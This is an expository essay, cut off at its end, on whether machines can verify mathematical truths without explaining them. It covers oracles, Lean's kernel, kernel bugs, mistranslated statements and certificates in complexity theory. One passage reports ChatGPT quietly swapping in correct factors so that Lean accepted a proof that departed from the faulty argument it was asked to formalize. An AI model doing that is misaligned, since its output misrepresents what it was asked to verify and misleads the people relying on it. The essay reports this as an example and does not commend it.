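# Explanation and verification in machine reasoning: can a system know that something is true and not why?

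## Two questions about one statement

To verify a statement is to establish, by a reliable procedure, that it is true or that a proof of it is valid, while to explain it is to say what makes it true. Philosophers have distinguished the two since Aristotle. The distinction now matters in practice because AI systems are settling a growing number of mathematical questions, and they may or may not be able to explain why their answers are true.

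### A box with two lamps

An imaginary box has a keyboard, a green lamp and a red lamp. When its owner types in a mathematical statement, the green lamp comes on if the statement is true and the red lamp comes on if it is false. The box is never wrong, and it does nothing else. It is a simpler version of PYTHIAGORA, the fictional computer that Rav introduced in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999) to ask what proofs are for.

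Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs, which are arguments, mostly in prose with symbols, that convince competent readers that a statement must be true. A formal proof is stricter. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, calls it a derivation and defines it as a finite sequence of formulas in a fixed symbolic language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed set of rules. One such rule takes "A" and "if A then B" and yields "B". A machine can check a formal proof line by line, but, as Pelc recalls, no machine can decide for every formula of a sufficiently strong theory whether a formal proof of it exists. The lamp box would decide that too, because "this formula has a formal proof" is itself a mathematical statement. No program could therefore do what the box does, so the box can only be a thought experiment.

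Its owner would still be the best-informed mathematician alive. They could settle an open conjecture by typing it in, and would waste no time on false hunches. They could find numerical answers by repeated halving, since twenty questions of the form "is it greater than this?" are enough to pick one number out of a million. They could even get proofs, though the box prints none. They could ask whether a statement has a formal proof shorter than a million symbols, then whether the shortest such proof (the alphabetically first, if there are several) begins with a bracket, and so on until they had the whole text, one symbol at a time. But some truths have no proof from the chosen axioms, as Gödel showed in 1931 for any consistent, mechanically specified system with a modest amount of arithmetic in it, and for those the owner would have only the green lamp.

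But the proof that the owner spells out, though the shortest, may not help anybody. It may run to thousands of lines of symbols and teach the owner nothing beyond what the green lamp had already shown. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, draws the same lesson from PYTHIAGORA, that proofs carry methods, constructions and connections to other problems that bare verdicts lack. This is why mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, report Rav's starker conclusion that the oracle would be the doom of mathematics, though a utopia for those who identify mathematics with formal correctness.

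The physicist David Deutsch makes a related argument about science in *The Theory of Everything* (1996). He imagines an oracle that predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers give it the design of a spaceship, and it predicts that the ship will explode on takeoff but cannot tell them how to prevent the explosion. To improve the design, they would first have to understand how the ship was supposed to work.

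This argument is somewhat weaker against the lamp box, because the box accepts statements that begin with "there is", while Deutsch's oracle takes one fully described experiment at a time. To the extent that a design can be put into equations, the box's owner can search for one that works without understanding it, just as the owner can search for a proof. But the owner cannot type in "this proof shows why the theorem holds" unless someone first defines those words mathematically.

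### What "why?" can ask for

The box would immediately confirm that 123,456,789 is divisible by 9. A person who hears this statement and asks "why?" may want any of three things.

The person may want evidence: *why believe it?* Long division supplies it. Nine goes into the number 13,717,421 times and leaves nothing over.

Or the person may want to know what makes the statement true. Every power of ten is one more than a multiple of nine, so a number leaves the same remainder when divided by nine as the sum of its digits does. Here the digits add up to 45, which is a multiple of nine. Unlike the long division, this explanation also shows that the number would still be divisible by nine if its nine digits were in any other order.

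The request may instead be about the speaker, as in *why did you say so?* A person may have done the division or remembered the fact from school. A program may have used a calculator or reproduced a sentence from its training data. In all these cases, the statement could still be true because of the digit rule. But a system that used a calculator and then gave the digit rule as its own reason would misreport how it got the answer, even though its explanation of the arithmetic was correct.

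In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel separated requests for explanation from requests for evidence. He gave "why do the planets move in elliptical orbits?" as an explanation-seeking question. But if a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, and a listener asks why that should be so, the listener wants grounds for the forecast. Hempel called such questions reason-seeking, or epistemic, and suggested that "why should it be believed that p?" is a less misleading way to put them. Salmon (1978) warned that confusing other why-questions with requests for scientific explanation can sow "endless philosophical confusion".

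A lamp is an odd answer even to a request for evidence. Aberdein (2018), in *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*, compares PYTHIAGORA with a story by the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko about a community of Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is such a genius that "Simon says" comes to count as a proof. Tymoczko had in mind the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which relied on a computer, and he saw no formal difference between trusting the computer and trusting Simon. Both are appeals to authority, though the computer can be a *warranted* authority. The box can be one too, but its green lamp gives the owner a reason for belief only if the owner has other evidence that the lamp is reliable, such as a long record without errors.

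Hempel thought the two requests were connected in one direction, because any adequate explanation of a fact must also supply potential grounds for believing it. The digit rule fits this claim, since anyone who follows it can skip the long division. Outside mathematics, the claim is open to dispute. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, discusses a mayor who contracts paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. The syphilis explains why he has the disease and his brothers do not. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so his infection would have been poor evidence that he would develop it. Explanations that are proofs avoid this problem, because a theorem must be true if it has a valid proof from true premises.

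### Aristotle's planets

In the other direction the connection breaks down even where the evidence is conclusive. Planets, unlike stars, do not twinkle, and Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, builds two deductions on this:

- The planets do not twinkle; what does not twinkle is near; therefore the planets are near.
- The planets are near; what is near does not twinkle; therefore the planets do not twinkle.

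Both deductions are valid, and Aristotle took all their premises to be true, but only the one that starts from nearness explains its conclusion. The planets' nearness causes their steady light, not the reverse. The deduction that starts from the steady light therefore establishes that the planets are near without explaining why. Aristotle treats the moon in the same way. One can infer that it is a sphere from the way it waxes, but it waxes that way because it is a sphere.

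A program that checked these deductions for validity would accept both, and their logical form does not show which one is the explanation. The explanation is the one that derives a fact from what it depends on. For planets and light, this dependence is causal. In mathematics, where no fact causes another, it is much harder to say what the direction of dependence could be, or whether there always is one.

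An explanation can also be partly wrong even when the fact and the inference to it are correct. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle explained twinkling by a visual ray that reaches the planets at full strength but is quivering by the time it reaches the stars. There is no such ray, and stars twinkle because moving air disturbs their light. Planets are near enough to appear as small discs, over which the disturbances average out. Aristotle was therefore right that the planets are near and that their nearness explains their steady light, but wrong about the mechanism.

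### Why the two questions are not independent

Aristotle also put the questions in an order: "When we know the fact we seek the reason why". In the 1960s the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger made this order a condition on the question itself by holding, as van Fraassen reports it, that "why P?" presupposes P. If someone asks why a conductor warped during the short circuit when it had warped much earlier, the right response is to point out the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a corrective answer and notes that most theorists do not count it as a direct answer.

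In van Fraassen's own analysis, a why-question also comes with a set of alternatives and some understanding of what sort of reason is relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the second. A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one relevant reason is true.

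The question "why is it true?" presupposes that the statement is true and that there is a reason why. If the lamp box shows red, the statement is false and the question does not arise, so a system that still gives a reason has failed at both verification and explanation. A green lamp establishes that the statement is true, but not that there is a reason. Some mathematical truths may be coincidences, and an owner who asks why one of them is true misses nothing by getting no answer.

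### Three strengths of the claim

Real systems differ from the lamp box in their output. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software in which people or programs write formal proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. A rejection means less than the box's red lamp does, because a statement can be true even if the formal proof contains a slip. A *language model*, the basis of current chatbots, is a neural network trained to continue text. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark that scores only the final answer treats the model as a lamp box, whatever else the model wrote.

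The claim that a machine can know that something is true and not why may mean only that some *possible* system can answer "why believe it?" but not "why is it so?". A single clear case would establish this. The lamp box is a doubtful example because nobody could build one, but anyone can write a program that divides a number by nine and lights a green lamp when the remainder is zero. This program is a lamp box for one narrow kind of statement, and nothing in it corresponds to the digit rule. The example would fail only if the division were itself the explanation, but saying that 123,456,789 is divisible by nine because nine goes into it exactly seems to restate the fact rather than give a reason for it.

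The claim that *present AI systems* are like this is much bolder, and only tests of those systems can support it. Enayat finds that Rav's oracle now "appears rather technologically modest", because current systems also propose intermediate results, construct large parts of proofs and offer alternative explanations. They certainly produce such texts, but tests must establish whether the texts explain anything. The claim would gain support if models produced right answers but, on the same problems, arguments that experts found faulty, or if they failed to identify what would change under different conditions. It would lose support if experts accepted and could use a model's explanations of results that its training text did not explain.

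An output that lacks an explanation does not show that the system could not give one, because it might have done so if asked. Similarly, if people do not yet understand a machine's proof, that is mainly a fact about their understanding. To show that a system could not explain its result, someone has to ask it for an explanation and ask well.

The strongest version of the claim is that *any system that only verifies* must lack the explanation. No experiment can establish that this must be so. It needs an argument, and one counterexample would refute it. If "only verifies" means "does not explain", the claim is trivially true. If it means that every output is a verdict on some statement, then the owner who spells out a proof symbol by symbol from such verdicts is a problem for the claim, because the resulting text might, with luck, be the proof that shows why the theorem holds.

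A defender can reply that the owner, not the box, chose the questions and recognised the answer. Van Fraassen's view of explanation gives this reply some support. He imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests and argues that no why-question would arise for it. The being would have all the information needed to answer any specific request, but that information "is, in and by itself, not an explanation".

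An example from Aristotle is harder for the defender to answer. He remarks that someone standing on the moon during an eclipse would see the earth blocking the light, and so would learn at once that there was an eclipse and why. A verification method can work similarly if it establishes a fact through the reason for it. For example, a program can test whether a number is divisible by nine by adding up its digits. It outputs only a verdict, which it reaches through the property that explains it, but it contains no account of why the method works. Whether the program has the explanation depends on whether having one means using the reason or being able to state it.

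## What a proof checker establishes

Proof assistants are the real systems most like the lamp box. Their kernels also give only verdicts, but a kernel needs a proof as well as a statement, so its input may already contain the reason the statement is true. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A very short Lean proof is enough to show what its kernel checks.

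### From the statement to the verdict

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd as an example in his slides. With a two-line proof, the file could read:

```
import Mathlib

def IsOdd (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_times_itself (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, hk⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
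```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The next defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The theorem's *statement*, between its name and the sign `:=`, is that if n is odd, then n times n is odd.

Everything after `by` is the *proof script*, a list of instructions called tactics. The tactic `intro` assumes that n is odd, meaning that n = 2k + 1 for some number k, and names this equation hk. The `exact` line then gives 2k² + 2k as the number that shows n² is odd. The tactic `ring`, which handles routine algebra, proves the remaining equation, (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

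When Lean runs the script, it builds a *proof term*, a single expression with no tactics left in it. Here the term is a function that takes a number k with a proof that n = 2k + 1, and returns the number 2k² + 2k with a proof that n² is one more than twice that number. The kernel works out which statement the term proves by checking that each part fits the parts around it. It accepts the proof if that statement matches the theorem.

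The kernel never receives the script, so it makes no difference whether a person, a tactic or a language model came up with a step. If someone changes 2k² + 2k to 2k² + k, the algebra fails and the script doesn't produce a correct term. Choosing 2k² + 2k is the one idea in the proof, but nothing in the term marks it as such. The routine algebra from `ring` takes up far more of the term, and the kernel checks every part of the term in the same way.

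The term does not record why its author took this route either. Another script could prove that the product of any two odd numbers is odd, because (2j + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2jk + j + k) + 1, and then use the same number twice. That proof would show that the result does not depend on the two factors being equal. A third script could prove an irrelevant theorem along the way. The kernel would accept all three terms.

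### Why a small kernel earns trust

Tactics can be long, complicated and full of errors without endangering the result, because the kernel rejects any invalid term they produce. This design satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created the early proof assistant Automath. The part that people have to trust then stays small however much mathematics they build on it. Mathlib alone has nearly 300,000 theorems, by Hales's count.

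A user who has not followed the proof still has to trust something. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released that October. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". His point repeats Tymoczko's comparison with the Martian genius Simon. Lean has an advantage over Simon, however, because anyone can write a second checker and run the same proof through it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

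Second checkers can fail too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, but de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from `False`, so the bug could have made the kernel accept any statement.

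A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the false disproof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that independent checking has achieved little for the effort it takes. He knows of no case in which a separate checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies, in effect, that the false proof needed unrelated bugs in two programs, and that the nanoda bug already had a fix. Both points are fair. The lack of known cases may mean that the checkers are weak or that there were few errors to catch, and one incident cannot show which.

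Paulson favours a tradition that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which a program can create a theorem only by applying the rules of logic and need not store the steps. The theorem is as trustworthy as the code for those rules. But the program may finish with a theorem and no proof term, which makes it more like the lamp box than Lean is.

The stronger remedy for kernel bugs is to prove that a checker has none. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" here means that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, an interpretation that makes all of it true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. It is also fast enough for practical use, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Con-ron, a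 translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against bugs in the software that runs con-leche. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

The consistency proof still depends on the official kernel that checked it, since an error there could in principle have let a faulty proof through. It also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Gödel showed, a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency.

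Trusting Lean's logic doesn't require unusual assumptions, though. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that a statement of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about natural numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in standard set theory with an extra axiom. The axiom is that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number. Someone who trusts that set theory has the same grounds for trusting Lean's logic about these statements.

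### Buzzard's four questions

No verified checker can find out whether a theorem says what its author meant. Lean's reference manual makes this limit explicit, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, puts it first in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He sets out four questions for anyone who reads that phrase in an announcement, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

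1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard's example for the first question is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would soon find the error. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

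Reading the statement can be a large task. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure what the theorem says, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the classification false and so unprovable. But it reverses the usual order of understanding a statement before asking whether it is true.

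Buzzard found that the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with such code. One of those papers presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, though a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

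To answer the second question, someone has to run the code, and a long proof needs more than a laptop. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He could not vouch for any of it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The third question is needed because compiled code can have gaps. Authors use the word `sorry` as a placeholder for an unwritten proof, and Lean can show a theorem as proved even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. An author can also add an axiom that assumes what was supposed to be proved. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator to guard against both. Someone trustworthy writes the statement, and the tool checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. For this purpose, the manual puts unreviewed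 AI-written code in the same category as code written to deceive. Breitner, though, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

The four questions are largely independent. *The Footprint Moved*, published on Artificial Wasteland, a website that language models write, applies them to the site's 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but the site had to correct thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove.

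### When a true theorem has the wrong meaning

In Lean, 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. Lean's designers wanted subtraction of natural numbers to always return a natural number, so they made it return 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The convention is convenient and harmless to those who know it.

Suppose someone states that there are two different natural numbers a and b with a − b = 0. A reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will think this false, but it is true in Lean, where 3 − 5 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because it checks the statement according to Lean's definition of subtraction and has no access to the reader's.

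Lean has a similar convention for the least member of a set of natural numbers: the function that finds it returns 0 when the set is empty. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses this convention to argue that faithful translation into Lean is impossible in general. Suppose that a textbook defines m as the least n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and makes the seemingly trivial remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, it has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no such m and no such r. A careless translation nevertheless makes m equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the kernel accepts the remark as a theorem about r, which the textbook failed to define.

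To avoid this mistake every time, a translator would have to find out whether m exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for all equations with nine or more unknowns besides n. This holds even if the program has an oracle for the halting problem, which tells it whether any given program ever stops, something Turing showed no program can decide. They make the problem harder without limit by defining m with longer chains of "for every" and "there is". They conclude that no program can always respond with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal to translate.

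The theorem is sound, but it applies only to a translator that must get every case right. It does not apply to one that may sometimes answer "I don't know", or one that writes "suppose that m exists" into the translated theorem, where a reader can see it. The result also does not show how often definitions like this one occur in ordinary mathematics.

Researchers at Meta announced in 2026 that they had used AI to translate large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems checking most of the translations for faithfulness. For one of the books, they reported success on 56% of the statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one of these without a fatal error.

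### Two proofs of one theorem

Even when a formal statement matches the original claim, its proof may not match the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn a faulty argument into a Lean proof. The argument was for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative for every x between −1 and 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the kernel accepted it, but the written argument was still wrong.

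The same can happen whenever the kernel's acceptance is the only test of success. The model revises its attempt until the kernel accepts it, and nobody compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

A far more prominent case is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow under a suitable force can break down in finite time, and released a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they are different arguments.

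One discrepancy concerns a step that bounds a function and its first m derivatives in terms of another function, F. The paper's version requires m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers k. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to converge. The Lean proof uses one more derivative to get terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and does not establish the step as the paper states it.

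The two proofs also use different methods in a later step. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure by a quantity that depends only on the size of a velocity difference. The Lean proof uses an inequality about derivatives, and its bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. Neither bound obviously follows from the other.

Neither finding casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes it, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Two analysts working separately on the same proof might well differ in such details. OpenAI had described the Lean files as formalizations of the paper's *results*, and a different argument can prove the same result.

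The finding matters for anyone who takes the paper as the explanation and the Lean proof as its guarantee. The Lean proof gives a reason to believe the theorem, while the paper offers an explanation of why it is true. If they use different arguments, the kernel's acceptance supports the paper's conclusion but does not test its reasoning. A false explanation of a true theorem could survive this way, much as Aristotle's visual-ray explanation survived because planets really do shine steadily. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the problem, because someone would then have to check the translation.

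### Is a proof term a reason?

A kernel outputs only a verdict, which does not explain why a theorem is true. But constructive logic gives grounds for thinking that the proof the kernel receives and checks is an explanation.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a mental construction that proves it. Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov worked out what such a construction has to be for each form of statement, in what logicians call the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation. A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that there is an x with some property is a particular x together with a proof that it has the property.

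Haskell Curry and William Howard found that proofs in this sense correspond to computer programs, and statements to the types of those programs, which specify what sort of thing a program takes in and gives back. Lean follows this correspondence. Its term for the theorem about odd squares is a method of the required kind. Given 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, it yields 12, and 25 = 2 × 12 + 1. On Brouwer's view, the theorem holds because of the term itself, and no further fact behind it makes the theorem true.

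One reply appeals to proof irrelevance, the rule in Lean's logic that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. One proof that some integer has the square 4 may use 2, and another may use −2. Lean treats them as the same proof, so nothing later in the file can depend on which number was used. Artificial Wasteland reports a small real example, in which a new release of Lean silently put a different library proof inside one of the site's theorems. This changed the list of axioms behind the theorem but not the theorem itself. If proof terms are reasons, Lean's logic ignores the differences between reasons for the same statement.

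Programmers who use Lean to verify software often take the same view. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters. He allows exceptions because programmers may have to repair a proof when the code changes, and because a complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. These exceptions concern maintenance and computing resources, not whether the proof explains the result.

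A constructivist can answer that Lean's designers chose proof irrelevance. Other systems keep track of which number a proof offers, and even in Lean the two terms remain different texts that a person can read and compare. This answer seems right. Proof irrelevance shows that the kernel does not use the reason as a reason, but the proof may still contain it.

Some proof terms, however, fail to be reasons even by the constructivist's standard. Lean's usual axioms allow proofs that something exists without giving an example of it. A well-known proof shows in this way that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Either √2 to the power √2 is rational, and so is an example, or it is irrational, and raising it to the power √2 gives 2. Lean's kernel accepts this proof even though it does not determine which case holds and so gives no definite pair of numbers.

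The objection has trouble even with proofs that use no such axioms. To prove in Lean that 9 divides 123,456,789, one can use a tactic that makes the kernel carry out the division, and the resulting proof term contains nothing about digits. One can also use the rule, included in Mathlib, that 9 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of its digits. Both proofs are constructive and the kernel accepts both, but only the second gives a reason that also applies to every rearrangement of the digits. Naming the quotient seems only to restate that 9 divides the number, though a constructivist may insist that the quotient is what makes the statement true.

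Even when a term contains the reason, the reader may be unable to find it. The idea behind the theorem about odd squares is easy to spot because the script is two lines long. Whatever ideas make Fermat's Last Theorem true are presumably somewhere in Anthropic's 13 million lines, in the same notation as the routine algebra. To explain the theorem, someone would have to pick them out, and the kernel's check doesn't help with that.

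The software around the kernel can give some explanation. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about a difficult proof of his, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), the team verified the proof, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Lean guided the team by continually displaying what they had assumed and what they still had to prove. This display is part of writing the script and is gone by the time the kernel receives the term.

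## Certainty without reasons in the theory of computation

A proof accepted by Lean's kernel may still contain the reason its theorem is true, even if that reason is very hard to find. The theory of computation, which studies what programs can do and how many steps they need, offers clearer cases, where it is possible to say exactly what a verifier has and what it lacks.

### Composite numbers without factors

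A whole number is composite if it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The obvious way to show that 91 is composite is to name its factors, 7 and 13. Fermat's little theorem gives another way. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 on division by 91.

By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91. But 2¹² is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1, and so does 2⁸⁴, which is a power of 2¹². Therefore 2⁹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. This proves that 91 is not prime without identifying any of its factors.

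The proof of Fermat's theorem shows why the factors of 91 matter. Because 91 is odd, doubling every number from 1 to 90 and keeping only the remainders on division by 91 gives the same ninety numbers in a different order. So 2⁹⁰ × (1 × 2 × … × 90) leaves the same remainder as 1 × 2 × … × 90. If 91 were prime, one could cancel the product from both sides and conclude that 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 1. The cancellation fails because 7 and 13 are both among the ninety numbers, which makes the product a multiple of 91 and both remainders zero. The remainder of 2⁹⁰ is actually 64, which shows that the cancellation fails but not which numbers cause the failure.

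The test can prove that a number is composite, but not that it is prime. 3⁹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 91, as it would if 91 were prime. But 3⁴⁵ leaves remainder 27, and 27² is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1. So 91 divides 27² − 1, which is 26 × 28, although it divides neither 26 nor 28. It must therefore share a factor with each, 13 with 26 and 7 with 28. The test with 3 fails to show that 91 is composite, but its intermediate steps lead to the factors, while the test with 2 proves that 91 is composite without identifying any factors.

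A number can be proved composite long before anyone finds its factors. The Fermat numbers are Fₙ = 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, and a test by Théophile Pépin, related to Fermat's, determines whether they are prime. For n > 0, Fₙ is prime exactly when 3 to the power (Fₙ − 1)/2 leaves remainder Fₙ − 1 on division by Fₙ. According to the mathematician Aiichi Yamasaki, this test showed in 1905 that F₇, a 39-digit number, is composite. Morrison and Brillhart found its two prime factors in 1970, so for 65 years mathematicians knew that F₇ was composite without knowing either of them.

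The Fermat numbers F₂₀ and F₂₄ became the standard examples of numbers proved composite without a known prime factor. F₂₄ has more than five million digits, and the computation that proved it composite in 1999 took about half a year. Yamasaki lists both as having no known prime factor in 2017. F₁₄ and F₂₂ were in the same position until 2010, when factors of both were found. As of 2026, MathWorld gives complete factorizations only for F₅ to F₁₁.

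Pépin's test on F₂₄ takes 16,777,215 squarings, each followed by a division by a number with five million digits. If someone found a factor p, anyone could check it by starting with 2 and squaring 24 times, keeping only the remainder on division by p each time, and checking whether the last remainder is p − 1. Without a factor, the team needed other grounds for trusting its result. *The twenty-fourth Fermat number is composite* describes how the team stored remainders along the way and used a different method on many other machines to recompute the stretches in between. The team also deposited the final remainder in case anyone found a factor later.

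Pépin's test gives full reason to believe that F₂₄ is composite, but it leaves open why, since a composite number has factors and nobody knows what the factors of F₂₄ are. A program that runs the test is therefore a better example than the program that divides by nine of the modest claim that some possible system knows that something is true without knowing why. The proof also meets a requirement that a constructivist may raise, that a proof that a factor exists must supply one or at least a method for finding one. Trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number divides F₂₄ is sure to find a factor, though it could take billions of years.

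No one has shown that the gap between knowing that a number is composite and knowing its factors has to last. RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two primes, created as a factoring challenge. Any laptop could have shown in moments that it was composite, but its factors stayed unpublished until *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave them. Weis had found them with the help of Claude. Nor has anyone proved that factoring must be much harder than testing. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) even gives a Lean proof, which its own authors had not read, that a program can factor any N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. F₂₄ therefore shows that one method of verification leaves out the factors, not that every method must.

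### Certificates for "yes"

A factor is an example of a *certificate*, a piece of data that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson define NP in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* using a checking program. If the answer for an input x is yes, some string w, called a witness, makes the program accept x. If the answer is no, the program rejects x whatever w is. The length of w and the program's running time must both be *polynomial*, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The definition does not require w to be quick to find.

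In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a program can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

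Now suppose that no 300 users are all friends with one another. A list of every group of 300, identifying two members of each who are not friends, would prove this, but it would be far too long to count as a certificate. The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers.

Some "no" answers do have short certificates. One example comes from the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. If four countries all border one another, three colours are not enough, and naming the four proves it. But a country surrounded by a ring of five others also makes a fourth colour necessary, even though no four of those six countries all border one another. Rings with an odd number of countries could be accepted as another kind of certificate, but some maps that need a fourth colour contain neither pattern. Nobody has found a system of short certificates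 that covers every such map, or proved that there is none. Programs that solve these problems can print proofs of a "no", but some of the proofs are enormous.

Questioning a prover can sometimes convince a verifier that a claim is true when no short proof is known. Goldreich and his co-authors discuss graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a short proof that they are isomorphic, but the three knew of no short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. In their solution, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than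 one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore excellent evidence that the graphs are not isomorphic, but they don't show the verifier how the graphs differ.

### Getting a solution out of yes-or-no answers

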